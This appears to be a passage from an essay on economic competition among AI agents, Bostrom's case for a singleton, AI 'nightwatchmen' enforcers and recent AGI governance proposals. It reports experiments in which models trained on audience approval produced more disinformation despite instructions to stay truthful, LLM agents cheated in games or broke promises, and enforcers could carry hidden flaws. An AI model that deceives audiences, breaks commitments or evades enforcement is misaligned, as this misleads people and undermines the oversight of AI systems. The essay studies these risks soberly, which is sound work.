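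Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, studied something closer to a society in which agents must work to survive. Six agents each began with 38 units of energy and needed 3 a day to stay alive, so they could last 12 days without income. Each day brought three paid tasks, and the agents elected a leader. The leader assigned the tasks in half of the main runs, and a computer assigned them at random in the rest. Nobody told the agents to lend, but they made 18 loans across 12 runs, and about 30 times a gift or loan enabled an agent to meet the next day's energy needs.

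Leaders with real power left work unassigned on nearly three fewer days per run, and the longest time any agent went without work was shorter. They also gave themselves more of the tasks, and inequality rose. One candidate promised a voter a task, won, gave the work to others and later admitted breaking the promise. These results are a small example of the benefits and drawbacks of central allocation, but the alternative was a lottery, so they don't show how agents would have done if they could buy and sell the right to work.

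A tax can protect a commons while leaving decisions to individual users. *LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* (2025) simulated nine farming households along a river for 100 years. Without a tax, every household except three upstream was in debt within ten years. When each household paid a tax for the harm its water use did to the others, the whole community survived. Someone had to collect the tax, but the households could still decide what to grow. Central allocation of the water also helped the households downstream.

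### Selection by customers

The experiments so far mostly test how agents share things. In *Moloch's Bargain*, whose title comes from Alexander's essay, El and Zou (2025) tested whether competition changes how an AI behaves. Two small models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the winning version. In one variant they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

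With that variant, Llama's sales pitches beat those of the untrained model about 56% of the time, while the share that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. Its election messages won 55% of the time, and the share containing disinformation rose from 5.1% to 6.4%. The largest change was in Qwen's social media posts, which won 57.5% of the time. The share containing disinformation nearly tripled, from 1.7% to 4.8%, even though the model's instructions were to stay truthful. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches, in 520 of 925 comparisons.

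Deception and success did not always rise together. Disinformation in Llama's social media posts fell from 7.8% to 5.5% even though the posts became more popular. Under the simpler training, misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose from 0.9% to 1.4%, but sales barely increased. The experiment therefore shows that rewarding popularity can make a model less honest, but it doesn't show that dishonesty won the customers. The audience saw only the messages and couldn't check them against the facts, so it couldn't reward honesty directly.

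The audience chose among messages, and the researchers used those choices to change one model's behavior. No model copied itself, earned money or displaced a rival, so the experiment tests only part of the theory that competition erodes values.

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) added inheritance in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. Twenty agents used the same model to solve arithmetic problems and differed only in their written instructions. Each received 100 units of money per answer. When an agent went bankrupt, the program replaced it with one whose instructions were an altered copy of a successful agent's. In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the other, they paid 1 for each token (a piece of text) they wrote and nothing for wrong answers.

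Over 25 rounds, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the first market and fell from 37% to 10% in the second. An agent that wrote 309 tokens per problem, the average at the start of the second market, lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth round. Agents with instructions not to show their working survived longer and left more copies. In 8 of 10 runs, all the survivors descended from a single founder. No agent knew the rules or planned these results. The outcome depended on what the market charged for, which supports Boudry and Friederich's view that buyers can select for good conduct, but only if they check for it.

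*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) reports small language models that reproduce with inherited variation, though here too a program did the copying. The one full-scale model tested, among the smallest available, could not pass on all its abilities within the computing budget. The paper concludes that families of models competing for computing power and energy are still far off.

### From twelve rounds to centuries

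Short experiments can't detect slow selection. In the earlier example, the agents without music had a 1% advantage. Over 12 rounds, that would raise their share from 1 in a million to only about 1.13 in a million.

Lasting preferences are also hard to infer from these games. Rehm asked agents to vote on a law that would remove them from a starving community. 91% accepted their own removal when given a sentence about duty to the community, compared with 2.5% when given one about self-interest. An owner with settled goals might not change its mind so easily, so the behaviour of today's models is weak evidence of what such an owner would want.

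The games are more informative about which problems greater intelligence might solve. Unread messages and idle agents are failures of skill and should become rarer as models improve, but conflicts of interest may not. In *CoopEval*, the oldest model, GPT-4o, cooperated about half the time in most games without institutions, while the newer models almost always cheated. But when the models could sign contracts, the newer ones generally gained more than GPT-4o. Greater ability seems to make agents better both at exploiting a game without rules and at using good rules when they exist.

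In all of these experiments, the researchers' software kept the accounts and enforced the rules, and the agents had to accept the results. Superintelligent owners would have to build their own enforcement system and protect it, possibly against rivals clever enough to corrupt it.

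## The argument for a singleton, premise by premise

In the experiments, somebody outside the group enforced the rules. Bostrom argued in 2004 that a civilization of competing agents may need a permanent enforcer of its own. His argument has five steps:

1. By default, competition works against much of what we value, such as consciousness and activities worthwhile in themselves.
2. Trying to stop harmful kinds of agents from arising will not be enough.
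3. Someone therefore has to change the conditions of success so that eudaemonic agents can hold their own.
4. A local power that does this gives up some efficiency and falls behind rivals that don't.
5. Only a power without rivals, a singleton, can do it and last.

The argument starts from an assumption that Bostrom thought we had no strong reason to accept or reject. He asked what would follow if it were true.

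### Taxes, subsidies and bans

The crudest way to change the conditions of success would be to ban minds from outsourcing their thinking. Bostrom rejects this as wasteful, because outsourced modules would do many jobs best. He prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic agents, at whatever rates keep those agents thriving.

Suppose an economy has 100 agents. Ninety outsource most of their thinking and produce $10 a day each, while ten do all their own thinking and produce $9.50. A daily tax of 5 cents on each outsourcer pays for a subsidy of 45 cents to each of the others, so everyone takes home $9.95. Banning outsourcing would reduce output by $45 a day.

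Bostrom wants to protect a niche for eudaemonic agents. He would leave most other agents alone, because many would be harmless or useful, as other species are to humans now. Where other agents reduce the total resources available to eudaemonic agents, he would act against them, for example by limiting what they may own. He would also allow bans on creating the most dangerous types.

### Why Bostrom distrusts an unregulated market

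Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that a free market would be enough to support music and friendship without subsidies. The argument against subsidies is that people who value these things can pay for them, just as people take holidays without governments taxing investment to make sure they do.

Nobody enforces property rights perfectly. Eudaemonic agents could steal too, but they would be less productive, so Bostrom expects theft to move resources away from them on balance. Even perfect protection of existing property would leave unclaimed space to whoever got there first. This is a good argument for enforcing property rights better and extending them into space, but a weaker one for subsidies, since agents whose property is safe can pay for their own music.

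Values also change. Suppose one eudaemonic agent in 1,000 loses its eudaemonic values each generation, while one in 10,000 of the other agents acquires them. The eudaemonic share would eventually settle at about 9%, even if both groups grew at the same rate and neither stole anything. Error correction and safety pacts would slow the losses, but only among agents that chose to use them.

The remaining reason is free-riding. Suppose a million people would each pay $100 to be sure that eudaemonic agents exist in the distant future, and a fund of $10 million would guarantee it. If everyone gave $10, each would be $90 better off. But if one person's $10 raises the chance of success by one in a million, it is worth only a hundredth of a cent to that person. A tax would solve this, and so would a contract that takes effect only if everyone signs, but all million people are unlikely to sign. Inequality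 could also help, because an owner who valued the outcome at more than $10 million would pay for it alone.

### Whether competition is hostile by default

In a reply to Alexander's essay on Moloch, Hanson credits competition with everything that has gone right among living things. It has governed life on Earth for four billion years, including creatures with brains for at least half a billion, and he thinks those creatures' lives have been worth living on average. He expects our descendants' values to keep changing and can accept that. For example, if our descendants came to communicate by text instead of sound, music might become a minority taste while other arts flourished.

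Bostrom had already warned against trusting this record. Even if life died out before producing intelligent observers on 99.9% of the planets where it began, observers on the remaining planets would look back on a history of progress. Our survival is therefore poor evidence that life usually turns out well. This objection is weaker against Hanson's point about the quality of life, because creatures with miserable lives can be observers too. But people disagree about whether wild animals' lives are good on average, and no animal could copy itself or edit its own mind.

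The premise is most plausible for agents on subsistence wages or at an open frontier, and less plausible for owners with secure rents, who can afford some inefficiency.

### Whether prevention would fail

Bostrom gives only a supporting role to prevention, such as laws against building powerful AIs with goals hostile to human values. Such laws might achieve more than he expected, because a few companies now build the most capable systems with chips from a few factories. But they would have to apply almost everywhere, since one country that allowed such AIs could supply the rest of the world. Successful prevention would therefore also need global coordination, so the argument doesn't depend heavily on prevention failing.

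Bostrom's plan for a singleton in space relies on prevention too. In a footnote, he suggests giving every settler a basic desire to obey the singleton's laws, one of which would require all offspring to share this desire. The singleton would demand stricter checks as technology improved, so that the chance of defection approached zero. If such checks worked, settlers in a market order could also use them to preserve a love of music or a respect for property, though a singleton would have the advantage of being able to make them compulsory.

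A risk that approaches zero can still add up to certain failure. Suppose the chance of a successful rebellion starts at 1% per generation. If it halves each generation, the total risk over all time stays below 2%. If it instead falls to a half of 1%, then a third, then a quarter, and so on, a rebellion will eventually succeed. The number of colonies also keeps growing, so the risk per colony has to fall even faster.

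### Whether a local power must fall behind

Suppose each agent in the economy of 100 needs $9 a day for upkeep. A region that protects its ten eudaemonic agents has $95 a day left to reinvest, while a neighbour where everyone outsources has $100. If the neighbour grows 10% a year, the region grows 9.5%. If they start with equal wealth, the region's share of the combined total falls from 50% to 39% after a century and to 10% after about 480 years.

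Bostrom is therefore right that a region with a permanent subsidy would lose an endless race. But it could postpone the subsidy until the race was over, as the strategy-stealing argument suggests. It could also accept a smaller share if its neighbour couldn't take what it already had.

Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. In his account, a world government could prevent this, but so could strong coordination among many powers or a strong defensive advantage.

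A world government could come about by consent, by conquest or through a new creed. Someone in the year 600 who asked which state would come to rule the Middle East and North Africa might have compared Persia with Byzantium and missed the rise of Islam. Assadi also notes that the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to 15%, and imagines a similar leap taking a country from 15% to 95%. If that country gained on its rivals by the same factor as Britain did, its share would rise only to about 75%, though that might still be enough for conquest. A world government also might not last, and even one that survived for a million years would cover only a thousandth of the next billion years.

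Assadi borrows Ostrom's example of coordination without a ruler. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided the water into spots. They drew lots for starting places and moved along one spot each day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. They monitored and enforced the rules themselves.

States find it harder to bind themselves. Suppose two countries agree that one of them would have a 60% chance of winning a war. They could avoid the war by letting that country have 60% of the disputed territory, but the territory would make it stronger, and it might then demand more. Assadi suggests that each side could deposit money it would lose if it broke the agreement, or that the two could jointly build machines to enforce it.

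Jointly built machines create a new problem, because one side might hide a flaw in them. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to write honest-looking code that would rig a nuclear disarmament inspection. The winning program could make an object with very little nuclear material pass as a warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

Assadi illustrates defence with the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands. The sea protected their way of life from farmers for thousands of years, until ships could reach the islands. A defensive advantage can therefore preserve an inefficient way of life, but new technology can remove that advantage.

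If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three safeguards are missing, then

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defence)

where each probability assumes that the earlier safeguards are missing. Someone who gives each safeguard an even chance gets a minimum of 12.5%. To bring the minimum below 1%, they would have to give each one a chance of nearly 80%. This supports Assadi's modest claim that nobody should rule out an evolutionary future. It doesn't give the probability of a bad one, because a future that nobody chose could still turn out well.

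### The detour through permanent alliances

In an aside, Bostrom asks what would happen if property broke down and agents fought over resources. He points out that eudaemonic agents, though less efficient, wouldn't necessarily die out as a weaker plant species would, because they might not all be on the same side. Advanced minds might be able to prove that they had joined an alliance permanently, perhaps by letting others scan and adjust their motives. Some eudaemonic agents could then join the winning side in exchange for lasting protection.

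An independent eudaemonic group might have bargaining power out of proportion to its military strength. If two coalitions each have 45% of the military power and the group has 10%, whichever coalition recruits the group has a majority. If one coalition already has 60%, the group has much less to offer.

Bostrom concedes that a less efficient type could survive even a war in which property is not secure. But he argues that the war would be wasteful and might destroy everyone, and that some eudaemonic agents might survive only by suppressing the traits that made their lives worthwhile. The victorious alliance would also be a singleton, so he thinks it would be better to create one directly.

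But agents that can commit themselves permanently during a war could presumably do so before one. Independent owners could use the same technology to sign treaties they could not break. The possibility of permanent commitment, which saves eudaemonic agents in the detour, therefore also makes coordination without a central ruler more promising.

### When an enforcer counts as a singleton

A singleton, by definition, can prevent threats to its supremacy and control major features of its domain. Bostrom gives the example of a superintelligent machine that the people in its domain would hardly notice, because it would only guarantee security and perform a few other minimal tasks. An authority that only protects property and enforces a few bans is therefore a singleton if nobody can overthrow it or escape its reach.

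Forethought's AI nightwatchmen meet this test. Each colony's nightwatchman would stay strong enough to defeat any local challenge. It might monitor every large industrial site, and would stop any probe that didn't carry a copy of the nightwatchman. It would enforce contracts between star systems on request, and might collect taxes. If everyone voted for a new prohibition, all the nightwatchmen would adopt it. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which only provides defence and protects property and contracts.

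Looser arrangements are harder to classify, such as one in which neighbours unite against anyone who crosses a border but decide nothing else together. Bostrom counts a self-enforcing moral code as a singleton only if it is prescriptive enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across a whole society. A code that only forbids theft might not qualify. Assadi also finds the line between world government and strong coordination unclear. He isn't sure whether the United States was one state or many under its first constitution, the Articles of Confederation (1781–1789).

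Someone who wants only guaranteed property rights throughout space may already want a singleton in Bostrom's sense, so part of the dispute is about how much the highest authority may do. This broad definition makes Bostrom's conclusion easier to accept but less informative, because it covers both a nightwatchman state and a world dictatorship.

Even an authority that only enforces property makes a large political choice, because protecting holdings forever would make the inequality between owners permanent. As *contra the ai 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* points out, someone with 1,000 galaxies might be able to live about 1,000 times as long as someone with one.

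### Three degrees of control

| Authority | What it prevents | What it must monitor | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal enforcer | Theft, wasteful races, a few extreme dangers | Launches, weapons, large industrial sites | Subsistence wages, gradual loss of values |
| Ban on locusts | Agents that want growth for its own sake | The motives of new agents | Subsistence wages, waste by other agents |
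| Full control of reproduction | Unlimited copying, unwanted types of agents | Every computer that could run an agent | Abuse by the authority itself |

The reliability a minimal enforcer needs depends on the danger. Some actions, such as triggering vacuum decay, could destroy everything within reach if they are physically possible. Forethought wants the expected number of such failures across all civilizations to be far below one. With 10^22 stars in reach, the chance of failure at each star would have to be far below one in 10^22. Tax collection can be much less reliable, because a few evaders do little harm.

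The enforcers could also share a flaw. Suppose any single design has a 1% chance of a hidden bug that lets the enforcer turn on its colony. If every colony uses the same design, there is a 1% chance of losing them all. With 100 independent designs, each used in 1% of the colonies, there is a 63% chance that at least one has such a bug, but each bug affects only 1% of colonies. Using many designs is therefore safer if failures stay local, but more dangerous if one rogue colony could destroy the rest.

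Even a ban on locusts alone would require judging what agents want. Suppose one new agent in a million is a locust, and a test catches 99% of locusts while wrongly flagging one harmless agent in 1,000. Among a billion new agents, the test would catch 990 locusts and miss 10, but it would also flag about a million harmless agents. Banning particular conduct, such as burning star systems for speed, would be easier because inspectors could enforce the ban without knowing what agents want. The ban would also apply to half-locusts and to ordinary agents caught in a race.

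Carlsmith favours some restraint on locusts, but he compares that restraint to Cronus, who ate his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him. An authority that destroys new kinds of agents before they become powerful might also destroy better successors. Carlsmith later regretted the word "locust" because it suggests a pest.

Of the three, only full control of reproduction deals directly with subsistence wages. It also gives the authority the most power, because whoever decides which minds may exist also decides who can later vote or object. An authority that favoured conscious agents would have to identify them, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. Bostrom's taxes and subsidies have the same problem, though a mistaken tax does less harm than a mistaken ban on someone's existence.

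### Tyranny, stagnation and fixed mistakes

In *The Totalitarian Threat*, which Assadi quotes, the economist Bryan Caplan guessed that there was a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and last at least a thousand more. He lowered this to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and raised it to 25% if only one country remains. The numbers are guesses, but his reasons are good. With no other countries to compare with, a regime's elites would have no evidence that people could live better. The regime could also stagnate without falling behind, and could protect itself by following the simple rule "Avoid all change".

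Bostrom notes that people in a divided world can leave a badly run state, borrow ideas from its neighbours or watch a rival overtake it. A bad singleton would remove all these safeguards, though a good one might preserve some by maintaining varied societies within its borders. Nothing outside the singleton could force it to do so.

Past tyrannies were limited because rulers die and their successors often want something different. AI could also remove this limit. Assadi points out that AI systems need not age, and that their owners could reset them if their goals drifted. This would help a government preserve its values, whether they are good or cruel.

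Avoiding a singleton wouldn't eliminate the danger. In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that expansion into space could lead to war between worlds and to totalitarian rule on Earth and elsewhere. Crawford takes these risks seriously in *Brightening the Skies* but thinks they can be reduced. A tyranny in one colony would at least leave the others free, though strong defences could stop them from helping its victims.

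Hanson worries about decay even under well-meaning rulers. Assadi notes that organisms, laws, software and firms tend to decay, and Hanson thinks competition at the largest scale has been the only reliable remedy. He might accept the gamble on a single ruling AI if every alternative were nearly worthless, but he doesn't believe they are. Suppose a singleton would produce either the best possible future or a worthless one. If a competitive future would be worth half as much as the best one, the singleton is the better bet only if its chance of success is above 50%. If the competitive future would be worth 1% as much, any chance above 1% is enough.

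A singleton might also decide not to settle space. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson imagines that within a few centuries a strong world government could be managing population growth, economic competition and changes in values. Independent colonies could undo this control, and a single group that escaped and kept expanding could defeat the policy. He therefore thinks the government would be tempted to ban settlement beyond a manageable distance.

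A ban on space settlement would prevent anyone from burning the cosmic commons, but it would also leave almost all of the commons unused. Bostrom suggests that a singleton could postpone settlement until it had reliable ways to control the settlers. If its leaders were never satisfied with those controls, the delay would become permanent.

Minimal rules can also preserve mistakes. Forethought acknowledges that a code could be too broad and block moral progress, or so narrow that people find ways around it. Making the code easy to change would help people correct such errors, but it might also let an ambitious group take it over. Under the proposal, the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once the expansion of space had separated the galaxies, which would limit how long they ruled but leave colonists free to torture people in their own galaxy. The proposal's proponents say they would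 probably oppose it without strong guarantees that the AIs would enforce only the narrow code.

### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Most recent proposals aim to slow or share the development of AI without creating a single ruler. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that corporations build AGI under government rules, with shareholders from many countries and less risk that a state will seize their assets. The proposal relies much more on property than Bostrom's 2004 argument did, but the two are compatible because he said then that the long-run need for a singleton didn't settle which policies to support now. Wide shareholding would spread the gains among more people, but it wouldn't by itself stop the owners from competing over copying or territory.

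AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. In its scenario, it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down enough to prepare. Two governments that enforce a delay together are closer to Assadi's strong coordination than to a world government, unless their joint enforcement becomes impossible to challenge.

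Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* argues for preventing any single country from dominating the world after AGI. Even a democracy could become autocratic once its government no longer needed people as workers or soldiers. The essay suggests a multilateral AGI project, or a larger role for democracies outside the United States in making computer chips, but warns that these measures could intensify an arms race. Its sequel, *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, puts preventing autocracy at the top of its list of priorities. It argues that superintelligence tends to concentrate power because whoever can buy the most computing power gets the most thinking done.
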